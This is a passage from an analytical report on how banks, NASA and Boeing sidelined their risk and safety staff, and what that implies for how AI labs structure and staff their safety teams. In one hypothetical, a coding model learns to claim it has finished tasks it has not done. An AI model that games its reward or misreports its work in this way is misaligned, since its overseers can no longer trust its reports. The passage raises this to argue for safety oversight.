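The Federal Reserve wrote that such a vacancy "removes one layer of important internal oversight", but it gave more weight to other failings, especially how the bank managed its exposure to interest rates and sudden withdrawals. The risk staff had also been weak long before Izurieta left. In April 2020, examiners described them as lacking authority, tools and resources.

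The examiners' letter of 31 May 2022 to the board is more revealing than the empty post, because a new chief risk officer hired in April 2022 would have faced all the obstacles it describes. In the letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's regulator told the directors that the independent risk staff either lacked authority or had not used it effectively. The board's risk committee had not met privately with the chief risk officer, and it relied heavily on the chief executive to judge her performance. The managers' risk committees gave advice but made no decisions. Internal auditors left the independent risk staff out of their plans for 2020 and 2021, despite signs of weakness.

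### NASA's safety staff before Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The evening before the launch, NASA and the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets had discussed by teleconference whether to go ahead, and nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

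NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights. Several safety offices then lost staff or were reorganised, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less checking. But the shuttle was flying more often, so the remaining staff had more to check. At headquarters, one person spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall centre, which was responsible for the booster rockets, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

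A safety team can lose access to information even without a hostile manager. At NASA, one of the damaging changes came from the safety staff themselves. Engineers at each centre used to report flight-safety problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, but in 1983 the safety director at the Johnson centre submitted a change that ended most of this reporting. He later said he wanted to streamline a system that was no longer productive.

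The staff that NASA cut could have found a worsening problem with the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the rockets' joints, and one of these seals failed on Challenger. In the shuttle's first nine flights, engineers found only one problem with the seals in those joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the flights had one. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, the head of reliability and quality at Marshall, said that if his staff had assembled the figures, "the data just jumps off the page at you".

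The commission concluded that the accident "might have been avoided" if the safety programme had worked properly. It linked the programme's failure to the accident more specifically than any of the bank inquiries linked theirs, because it could name the analysis that nobody did. It is less certain that managers under pressure to launch would have acted on that analysis.

After the accident, NASA made its safety staff formally independent by creating a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's chief. After Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing another seven people, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the safety staff still depended on the people they checked.

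NASA's safety staff depended for money on the shuttle programme, which paid for safety work out of its own budget. The programme's funding therefore determined how much safety work it could buy from each NASA centre. The new head of safety set policy and gave advice but had no direct authority over the staff. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

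A piece of foam had struck Columbia's wing during the launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Safety staff attended the important meetings, unlike before Challenger, but they did not step in, and the board found them "largely silent". They lacked the resources to do their own detailed analysis, so they could only approve the programme's work or argue against people who had more data.

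The board thought that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. In its first briefings to the board, NASA said that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the board concluded that this "did not reflect reality".

### Boeing's certifying engineers

Some Boeing employees certify parts of its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. They have to put the FAA's requirements ahead of Boeing's schedule. The FAA used to appoint these engineers and deal with them directly, but since 2009 they have worked in a unit inside Boeing, under Boeing's managers.

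Two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The report documented several cases in which Boeing engineers did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. According to Business Jet Traveler, in some of these cases an engineer had raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but had not passed it to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

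Besides this arrangement, the committee blamed the crashes on Boeing engineers' faulty technical assumptions, managers' lack of openness and very weak oversight by the FAA, according to the announcement of its report, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

Congress then required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, used seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews, according to the FAA's February 2024 summary. Some of the certifying engineers told the panel that managers treated them differently because of their work and sometimes reassigned them (CNN, *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, 2024). Boeing had made changes to deter retaliation, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate, for instance through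 pay decisions. The unit was also losing experienced people. Boeing said it had taken important steps and had more work to do. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

The panel's method would suit AI labs better than an accident inquiry would, because it looked at how a working company treats its safety staff in general. But Congress ordered the review only after two crashes.

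### What outsiders could have seen beforehand

| Case | When the staff lost influence | Failure | Public trace before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual | By February 2008 | September 2008 | Changes of risk officer, without the reasons |
| MF Global | January 2011 | October 2011 | The new risk officer's contract and the old one's severance pay |
| Credit Suisse | 2017 to early 2021 | March 2021 | General news of cost and job cuts |
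| Silicon Valley Bank | Weak by 2020, post empty from April 2022 | March 2023 | A company filing, days before the failure |
| NASA, Challenger | From 1982 | January 1986 | The declaration that the shuttle was operational |
| NASA, Columbia | Never fully independent after 1986 | February 2003 | Official criticism from 1990 |
| Boeing | From 2009 | October 2018 and March 2019 | The system of certification by employees, but not the 2016 concerns |

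MF Global left the clearest public evidence. When it hired Roseman, it announced that he would report directly to the chief executive (*MF Global Hires Roseman as Risk Officer*). Comparing that announcement with the contract of his successor, Stockman, showed that the risk officer now reported to someone less senior. The annual report also disclosed that Roseman had received $1.35 million in severance. None of these documents mentioned that he had objected to the European bets.

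At Silicon Valley Bank, the public information came too late to be useful. Fortune (2023) found the vacancy in a filing from early March, the month the bank failed, and got no reply when it asked the bank who had managed its risks while the post was empty. The examiners' letter contained far more information, but it became public only after the bank failed. Federal law made it confidential, and the directors who received it could have faced criminal penalties for disclosing it.

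The warnings about NASA were public for much longer. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. An assessment team in 1999 and a task force in 2002 also found that the safety staff were not independent enough. But a 1996 review by NASA's outside safety panel would have reassured an outsider who relied on it, because it concluded that a plan to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks.

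An outsider would have noticed the job cuts at Credit Suisse but could not have known how many of those jobs belonged to experienced risk managers. Paul, Weiss cited news stories and earnings statements for the cost-cutting, but it found the figure of 37 departures through its own investigation.

The disasters came anywhere from months to more than a decade after the risk and safety staff lost influence. If an AI lab weakens its safety staff and nothing goes wrong for two years, outsiders have learned very little about whether the change was safe.

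### What the failures have in common, and how AI labs differ

At most of these organisations, somebody had noticed the danger. Roseman warned about the European debt, credit-risk staff at Credit Suisse worried about Archegos's collateral, and engineers at Boeing raised concerns two years before the first crash. Sidelining these staff mostly kept their warnings from changing decisions. A lab's published test results would not reveal this kind of failure, because managers might ignore even excellent tests.

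Success also made weak risk management look adequate. In 2021 examiners kept Silicon Valley Bank's management rating at "satisfactory", despite clear signs of weak risk management, because the bank was profitable and had not yet suffered losses as a result. Credit Suisse's risk staff raised their rating of Archegos between 2012 and 2016, partly because the fund's assets were growing, even though they noted its poor risk management. NASA treated each safe return as evidence that the damage it had seen on its flights was acceptable. AI labs face the same temptation to treat rushed tests as adequate whenever they release a model and no catastrophe follows.

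Government examiners can demand a bank's internal documents while it is still operating, but AI labs have no such examiners. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, but they would be there by its invitation, whereas a bank cannot turn its examiners away.

Even when examiners find a problem, regulators may not act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners knew it had no chief risk officer and could have cited it for breaking a federal rule, but they chose not to because it was looking for a replacement. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* records that Cathcart, who had worked under three regulators, found Washington Mutual's, the Office of Thrift Supervision, much more "light-handed" than the others. One examiner said colleagues mocked him as "the housing 'bubble' boy" for his gloomy forecasts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless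 practices at WaMu*.

The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank left a dated record of what they had told the board, and the Federal Reserve could check that record after the bank failed. An inquiry into an AI lab would have to rely much more on whatever records the lab itself had kept.

Banks and engineers also have better measures of danger. In October 2020 Credit Suisse's internal auditors counted 180 open breaches of credit limits caused by clients' new activity, which had been open for an average of 47 days, and another 824 caused by market movements, which had been open for an average of 100 days. NASA's engineers had predicted that hot gas would erode one type of seal by at most 0.070 inches, but on one flight they measured 0.171 inches. Managers could ignore these numbers but could not easily deny that a limit had been passed.

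AI labs mostly write their own limits, often in words, so a manager can overrule a safety team by questioning whether its finding exceeds a limit. For example, people argued over whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached OpenAI's Critical level. Managers can also dismiss breaches of numerical limits. Credit Suisse's risk managers distrusted a new model that calculated possible losses, so they discounted many of the breaches it reported. But the auditors could still measure how long those breaches stayed open, and outsiders have no comparable measure for any AI lab.

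### The firms that sidelined their risk staff and survived

Official inquiries follow disasters and don't examine banks that ignored their risk officers and did well, so these cases cannot show how often sidelining leads to failure.

Inquiries that examine only failed banks can't show whether sidelining risk staff makes failure more likely. Suppose 10 of 100 banks fail, and inquiries find that 8 of the 10 had sidelined their risk staff. If 72 of the 90 surviving banks had done so too, then 10% of the banks that sidelined their risk staff failed, and so did 10% of the others, so sidelining made no difference. If only 18 of the survivors had done so, 31% of the banks that sidelined their risk staff failed, compared with 3% of the others. The inquiry reports would be the same in both cases.

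Hindsight makes the problem worse, because investigators already know which client or seal to ask about. Paul, Weiss collected more than 10 million documents from Credit Suisse and its staff, and a search that large would probably turn up complaints about understaffing at any big bank. Clifford Rossi, a former risk officer at Citigroup, told ThinkAdvisor for *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) that his own post had been open for eight months before he took it in 2007. He thought such a gap could be a problem but was not very unusual. Citigroup isn't a clear example of a bank that left the post open and survived, though, since the government had to rescue it in 2008.

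NASA's shuttle flew 87 missions between Challenger and Columbia without losing a crew, although its safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money throughout. Someone who read the 1990 audit and predicted a disaster within the year would have been wrong, because the next one came more than a decade later. The dependence may have made each flight more dangerous, but one accident in 88 flights is too little evidence to show by how much.

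The Columbia board also studied three organisations with strong safety records: the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, its submarine safety programme and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rocket launches for the government. In all three, the engineers who set and waived technical requirements were independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Including successes is better than studying failures alone, but the board chose these organisations because they had succeeded. Others might have had equally independent engineers and failed anyway.

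Archegos offers a fairer comparison, because several banks dealt with the same client and faced the same fall in share prices. Nomura lost close to $3 billion, while Goldman Sachs lost very little. Investigators could have tested whether the banks with more senior and more independent risk staff demanded more collateral or sold sooner, but Paul, Weiss investigated only Credit Suisse. Statistical studies of bank risk officers attempt this kind of comparison across many banks, including ones that never had a disaster.

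## Does it matter whom safety staff report to?

Official inquiries study disasters, but economists have compared dozens of banks, including many that came through the 2008 financial crisis without serious trouble. Banks that gave their risk staff more standing tended to have smaller losses. There is much less evidence about reporting lines. A law that forced banks to appoint risk officers had no measurable effect on how risky the banks were.

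### Scoring a risk officer's standing

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scores 72 large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) on the strength of their risk management in each year from 1994 to 2009. Nearly all the information comes from public filings. The score combines six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether it includes an independent director with finance experience, and whether it meets more often than average.

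The pay ratio is the risk officer's total pay divided by the chief executive's, leaving out shares and options. If the chief executive receives $5 million and the risk officer receives $1.5 million, the ratio is 30%, close to the study's average of 31.3%. If the bank then replaces the risk officer with someone who earns $1 million, the ratio falls to 20%, which suggests that the job has lost standing. But the ratio also falls to 20% if the risk officer's pay stays at $1.5 million and the chief executive's rises to $7.5 million.

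American companies must publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of cases. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. In the imaginary bank, if that executive earns $1.25 million, or 25% of the chief executive's pay, they would put the risk officer's pay at 24%, when the true figure might be 8%. This assumption makes weak risk officers look stronger than they are, which should make it harder to find any benefit from strong ones.

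Ellul and Yerramilli did find that banks with higher scores had smaller extreme losses. They measured these losses by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, about 12 days a year. The typical figure was 4.7%, compared with about 4.4% for a bank whose score the year before was one standard deviation higher (a moderately large difference). Banks with high scores just before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

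It is less clear which of the six facts mattered. When Ellul and Yerramilli tested the pay ratio and the quality of the board's oversight separately, banks with better oversight before the crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it, while banks with a higher pay ratio mainly had better profits. Over the longer period, the researchers found no significant link between either measure and extreme losses when they compared each bank with itself in other years. A well-paid risk officer is therefore a weak sign of safety by itself.

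Mortgage defaults measure how well a bank controlled its risks more directly than share prices, which reflect what investors feared. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied lenders that made subprime mortgages and sold them to investors. Selling the loans gave these lenders less reason to check whether borrowers could repay, but stronger risk departments partly made up for this. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, Keys and colleagues measured a risk manager's power by their share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. Where that share was larger, fewer of the lender's mortgages defaulted.

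### Cautious banks may do both

These results could appear even if risk officers had no influence. Suppose one bank's cautious directors refuse to buy risky mortgages, and also hire a senior risk officer and pay her well. Another bank's directors want to grow quickly, so they buy the mortgages and give the risk job to someone junior. The cautious bank does better in the crisis, but it might have done so even if the two banks had swapped risk officers beforehand.

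Conversely, a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer to manage them. A simple comparison would then make strong risk officers look less useful than they are. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, banks that traded more derivatives and had less capital to absorb losses tended to have higher scores.

The study compared the explanations by looking at what banks did after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. Banks that suffered large losses that year did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did, and their risk management scores were lower in later years. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, so it could easily shape both the bank's investments and its treatment of risk staff.

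Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanent attitude like this. Higher scores were still linked to smaller extreme losses, and the link was stronger than in the comparison between banks. However, a new chief executive might cut a bank's risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. To rule this out, Ellul and Yerramilli needed something that changed the standing of a bank's risk staff without otherwise changing its appetite for risk.

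Many banks strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. To test whether stronger risk management reduces losses, Ellul and Yerramilli calculated the average improvement among other banks of similar size to each bank, and used it to predict that bank's own risk-management score from 2001 onwards. Suppose two banks are equally cautious, but the peers of one improved much more. If that bank follows its peers and then has smaller losses, its stronger risk staff are a likely cause. Banks with higher predicted scores did have smaller extreme losses.

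This method works only if the peers' improvement affected a bank's losses solely through its risk staff. That is doubtful, because banks of similar size may enter the same markets and copy each other's investments. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded only that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not entirely explain their results, and they thought both explanations were probably important.

### The few banks with a known reporting line

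Ellul and Yerramilli's main score leaves out the reporting line. For an earlier version of the paper (Ellul and Yerramilli 2010), they tried to record whether each bank's main committee of risk managers reported to the board or to the chief executive. They found no information in more than a quarter of cases, so they used the reporting line only in an alternative score.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether it mattered whom a bank's risk officer reported to. They recorded the reporting lines at 85 large American banks in 2006 and compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in the group lost about 26%. They adjusted for each bank's size, capital, loans and board. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did about 24 percentage points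 better than banks with neither this arrangement nor a risk officer who reported to the chief executive. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse than that same comparison group. Whether the risk officer was a member of the executive board made no significant difference.

A gap of 52 points is too large to accept without question. Only seven of the banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven did 70 points better than expected for some unrelated reason, the group's average would rise by ten points. Of the 31 banks with a risk officer on the executive board, 20 had neither arrangement, perhaps because the officer reported to someone else or because the bank did not disclose this. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no valid equivalent of the peer comparison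 to rule out hidden differences between the banks.

Their explanation may still apply to AI labs. A chief executive usually wants growth, and a risk officer who reports to the chief executive may struggle to draw attention to the risks of growth. By the definition used here, a safety team that reports to a lab's chief executive counts as independent. But a chief executive who has promised investors a launch date has much the same conflict of interest as the managers whose work the team checks. OpenAI's safety staff had this problem even before they moved into the research organisation.

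### What happened when the law required risk officers

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the United States reformed financial regulation with the Dodd-Frank Act. The Act and the rules that followed required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Economists could compare banks that were forced to add a committee or an officer with banks that had already done so by choice, to see whether a compulsory appointment reduced risk.

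*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) measured how much each group's risk changed after the law, mainly by how widely a bank's share price moved from day to day. It compared 14 banks that had to add a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Risk fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the new committees made no detectable difference. Only four banks had to add a risk officer. Their risk ended up higher than expected from the comparison with other banks, but four banks are too few to tell us much.

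The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and summarised the results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). They ran 120 versions of the analysis, with different risk measures and comparison groups. The new committee or officer significantly reduced risk in 3% of them, significantly increased it in 14%, and had no significant effect in the other 83%.

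This is good evidence against expecting large benefits from a compulsory post, but a study with so few affected banks could easily miss an effect as modest as the one Ellul and Yerramilli found. It doesn't contradict their finding, because they measured the standing of risk staff, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the post or committee existed. The law required the risk officer to report directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but the researchers could not tell from public filings whether banks obeyed. They suggested that some banks might have made the appointments without giving the appointees any power, which would be decoupling. They also wrote that their results don't cover banks that set up a risk committee voluntarily.

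A risk officer might even make a bank less careful. Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe research by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), who found that banks which hired chief risk officers between 1995 and 2010 went on to use more risky derivatives. The researchers attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks afterwards. The banks may instead have hired risk officers because they already planned to trade more derivatives. But a similar effect is plausible at an AI lab, where engineers might check their own work less carefully because a safety team exists to catch their mistakes.

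A board's actions may matter more than which posts exist. *Risk governance*, another study of American bank holding companies, found that those whose boards adopted risk-appetite practices, which involve deciding how much risk the bank should accept, performed significantly better. As in the earlier comparisons, these banks may also have been better run in other ways, which could explain the result.

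### Embedded and independent safety teams

Nobody can repeat these studies on frontier AI labs, because there are too few labs and they publish too little about their staff. The debate over whom safety staff should report to therefore rests mostly on argument and on cases from other industries.

Ellul and Yerramilli argue that a bank must find and measure a risk before anyone can control it, but that measuring it may not restrain people whose bonuses depend on taking it. Embedding a safety team mainly helps it find risks, while making it independent mainly helps it restrain the people who take them.

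Embedded staff learn about problems earlier. Suppose a lab is training a model to write software and rewards it whenever it reports that a task is finished. A safety engineer who attends the training team's daily meetings may notice in the second week that the model has started claiming to finish tasks it has not done. Changing the reward at that point would take a day. A separate testing team would receive the model two months later, when the lab could only retrain it at great expense, add a filter that catches some of the false claims, or release it as it is.

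Safety staff who work inside research teams find it easier to persuade engineers. An engineer is more likely to take advice from someone who has helped fix the training code than from a stranger who sends a list of requirements. Someone who works on a model every day can also suggest changes to its design, while an outside reviewer can mostly just approve it or object. OpenAI relied on arguments like these when it merged safety with research in 2026.

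But working closely with the training team also makes it harder for a safety engineer to object. Her manager runs the training project, decides her bonus and will be in trouble if the model is late. Even if nobody threatens her, she may decide that a doubtful test result is not worth a fight. After a year of working towards the same deadline, she may come to share the team's view of which risks are acceptable.

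If the head of training rejects a finding from an independent safety team, the head of safety can take it to someone who can overrule that decision. In an embedded team, the person who rejects the finding may also decide whether anyone higher up hears about it. An independent team can also have a budget that product managers can't take when a launch is late.

Independence does not guarantee any of this. NASA created an independent safety office after Challenger, but the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work. A separate team may also depend on the engineers for its data, so it may not know what to ask for. Staff at Google feared this when the company moved their team out of DeepMind.

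Which arrangement is better depends partly on how a lab is most likely to fail. The case for embedding safety staff is stronger if the main danger is that nobody will notice a problem, while the case for independence is stronger if people will notice but managers will ignore them. In most of the bank and aerospace disasters, somebody had noticed the problem, which favours independence. However, inquiries rarely hear about the problems that embedded staff fixed before anyone else knew of them. AI developers also understand their models less well than banks understand mortgages, so a lab is probably more likely than a bank to miss a danger.

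### The three-lines model

A company can have both kinds of team. Many banks organise their risk control using the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, revised in 2020. The first line consists of the people who take risks in their daily work, such as traders, and who are also responsible for controlling those risks. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line consists of internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board.

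In an AI lab, the team that trains a model would be the first line, together with any safety engineers embedded in it. It would run early tests for dangerous knowledge of biology and fix any problems it found. A separate safety team would be the second line. It would decide what test result counts as too dangerous, repeat some of the tests and object to a release if necessary. The internal auditors would not need to know much biology to check whether the safety team received the model on the promised date, whether it ran the tests that the lab's safety framework requires, and what managers did about the results.

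In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies manage risk, proposed that they adopt the three lines model. He argued that it could reveal risks that nobody was responsible for, make risk management more effective and help boards oversee managers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he focused on the third line, internal auditors who report to the board. He argued that they could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks than managers do, and that whistleblowers could go to them. Schuett conceded that this might not be enough, but thought labs should start with practices that other industries already use.

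Labs have parts of this arrangement. The internal checks, independent audits and board oversight that six companies accepted in the White House accord resemble the three lines. But at a lab where embedded engineers and the central safety team both answer to the head of research, the first two lines share a boss. The central safety team can still give useful advice, but it is poorly placed to challenge that boss.

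Having three lines does not prevent failure. Silicon Valley Bank had internal auditors, but for two years they left the independent risk staff out of their audit plans. Staff in each line may also become less careful because they assume another line will catch their mistakes, much as Pernell and colleagues suggested happens when a bank hires a risk officer. Auditors who mainly check procedures might approve a lab that ran every required test on time, even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything dangerous.

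### How an embedded team can keep its authority

A lab that embeds its safety staff with its engineers can protect some of the safety staff's independence by giving the head of the safety team a second reporting line to the board. She would work for the head of research from day to day but could take a disagreement to a board committee without his permission. The committee would also need to approve her pay and any decision to remove her. Otherwise the head of research could punish her for going to the committee, and she would probably stop doing it.

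Having two bosses is not enough. Washington Mutual's risk officer for home loans had two, and one of them ran the lending she was supposed to restrain. The committee also has to pay attention. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with a risk committee did worse in the crisis than similar banks without one, unless the committee met often. Their main estimate is that it had to meet about six or seven times a year for its bank to do better. The exact number is unreliable because it comes from a small group of banks. But Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with more active and experienced committees before the crisis had smaller extreme losses during it. At a lab, the committee should hold some meetings with the head of safety alone, because she may not want to describe a conflict with her manager in front of him.

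The team also needs its own budget. The board could set the team's staff numbers and compute once a year and require board consent for any cut. An embedded team with a protected budget may be freer to object than a separate team that has to ask the product division for chips every month. A fixed budget makes it harder for a lab to respond to a sudden shortage of compute, but the lab could let other teams borrow the safety team's compute if the head of safety agrees and they return it by a set date.

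Finally, safety staff need a way to put objections on record. Suppose an engineer notices that a model passed a safety test for hacking ability only because the testers gave it ten attempts instead of the usual hundred. She writes down the problem, the evidence and what would settle it, which is a rerun with a hundred attempts. Her manager has to reply in writing before the launch. If they still disagree, the objection goes to the board committee with both their names on it. The manager may be right, and the committee may still approve the launch, but there will be a written record of the objection.

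Lawyers may dislike such a record, because someone who sues the lab after an accident could obtain it. They might encourage staff to raise concerns by phone instead, or to describe a danger as an "opportunity for improvement". To catch this, the internal auditors could interview a random sample of safety staff after each major release and ask whether they had concerns they did not write down.

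## Which signs can outsiders see, and how much does each prove?

Outsiders almost never see a safety engineer's written objections or a lab's compute logs, so they have to rely on staff profiles, job advertisements, research papers, safety reports, tax filings and occasionally testimony. Most of these show where people work or how a company describes itself. Sidelining is a loss of resources, access or authority, which outsiders have to infer from this evidence.

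### Two headcounts for OpenAI

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to a live update from the trial, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Together, the figures seem to show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold in 21 months.

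The two men counted different jobs. Kokotajlo meant people working on how to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe. Kolter included the Preparedness team, the alignment team, the model policy team (which writes the rules for how models should behave), and the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations and carry out investigations. Both counts could have been right in August 2024 if OpenAI had 16 people on AGI safety and about 180 others working on filters, tests and rules for its existing models. OpenAI has also had time to hire since then.

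An estimate for the whole field also suggests that Kolter's definition is broad. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that have worked on technical AI safety and estimates that the field has about 600 full-time staff. If all of Kolter's 200 fitted the paper's definition of technical AI safety staff, one company would employ the equivalent of a third of the field.

Kolter's count fits the definition of the safety function used here more closely, but it could miss the loss that worried Kokotajlo. The count would stay the same if a lab replaced 14 AGI safety researchers with 14 people who write chatbot rules.

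The problem gets worse if a lab adds its ethics staff to the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half on AI safety and half on AI ethics, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. More than 95% did not engage with it substantially. Few people who study unfair lending decisions could take over testing a model for biological weapons knowledge.

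Neither count of OpenAI's staff is very reliable. Kokotajlo had left four months before giving his, and he was a critic of the company. However, Goldman named ten people who had left, so outsiders could check most of the drop against public profiles. Kokotajlo also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record, but the statement Goldman quoted gave no staff count. Kolter gave his number while testifying in court, so it is less likely to be careless, but he oversees the company from its board and depends on managers for much of his information.

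### Why a share says more than a count

Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, 200 of them in safety. A year later it has 8,000 employees, 260 of them in safety. The lab can truthfully announce that its safety staff grew by 30%, but their share of all employees fell from 5% to 3.3%. If the other employees are producing more models and products, each safety employee has more to check.

The best-known estimate of this share comes from a newspaper column, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which called it rough. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4%. Mentat points out that the column didn't define "safety" and that the average obscures large differences between labs, from two or three people at xAI to about 200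 at OpenAI.

The total looks too low. Without OpenAI and xAI, about 170 people remain for DeepMind and Anthropic. DeepMind had about 90 people on its responsibility team in 2026, and 30 to 50 on its alignment and frontier safety teams in 2024. If Olson counted both groups, only 30 to 50 people would be left for Anthropic, which seems very few for a company with separate groups for alignment, safeguards and testing. This could be because the figures come from different dates, but more likely the tally used a broad definition of safety staff at one lab and a narrow one at another.

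Safety staff as a share of all staff can mislead too, because hiring salespeople lowers it without giving safety testers more models to test. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that sales and related jobs rose from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's open roles in about a year, and from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's. Safety staff as a share of research and engineering staff would be a better measure, provided whoever is counting uses the same definition every year.

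### Staff profiles and job advertisements

LinkedIn profiles and personal websites show who has left a safety team and where they went, but they are often weeks or months out of date. Candela, for example, announced his move from Preparedness three weeks after it happened, and people who change teams inside a company may never update their profiles. A profile also can't show whether someone with "safety" in their title still gets early access to models.

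Counting staff from LinkedIn profiles is also imprecise. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) searched for machine-learning researchers at 403 consulting companies with about 3.3 million employees. Its central estimate was 1,121 people, with an 80% range of 252 to 3,165. According to the study, LinkedIn covers some regions poorly and résumés are a noisy guide to competence. The errors should be smaller for a frontier lab, which has far fewer employees and better-known researchers, but an outsider would still struggle to tell 180 safety staff from 220.

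Following named people is more reliable than estimating the total number of safety staff. An outsider could list everyone who signed a lab's safety reports in one year and check a year later who still works there and on what. A lab can inflate the total by giving product engineers safety titles, but that would not hide the loss of people on the list. The list misses staff who are never named publicly, and people can leave for many reasons besides being sidelined.

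Job advertisements show which roles a lab says it wants to fill, often before anyone starts work. Denain and Hutcheson warned that a listing might lead to one hire, ten or none, and that it doesn't show how many people already do the job. They gave no separate figure for safety roles, but in early March 2026 research of all kinds made up 7% of OpenAI's open roles and 12% of Anthropic's. OpenAI's 21 chip-design roles were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings, about 50 of them in research. With so few research listings, a few safety adverts appearing or disappearing may mean only that somebody accepted an offer.

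A lab can easily keep an attractive advert for safety jobs online without hiring anyone. The length of a leadership vacancy is harder to disguise, because outsiders can often find out when the old head left and the new one started. But a long vacancy may reflect a careful search, as it partly did at Silicon Valley Bank. A lab can also hide a vacancy by naming an interim head who has little authority.

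A long vacancy in a safety post is stronger evidence of sidelining if the lab fills its other senior posts quickly. If a lab takes ten months to replace its head of safety and usually takes nine to replace other senior managers, it is just slow at hiring. If it usually replaces the others in two, the safety post probably matters less to the company. The ten months without a head of Preparedness would be more informative if outsiders knew how long OpenAI's comparable posts stayed empty.

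### Counting safety papers

Papers give outsiders dates, names and a description of the work, but they appear long after the decisions that made them possible. If managers take away a team's compute in January, the team might still publish papers in June from experiments it ran the previous autumn, and the fall in output would not show until the following year.

Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed everything that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 papers relevant to safe AI development, sorted them into nine approaches, and considered which approaches the companies had business reasons to pursue. Three approaches had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives for the companies to pursue them: building misaligned models to study them, studying risks from interactions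 between AI systems, and designing systems that are safe from the start.

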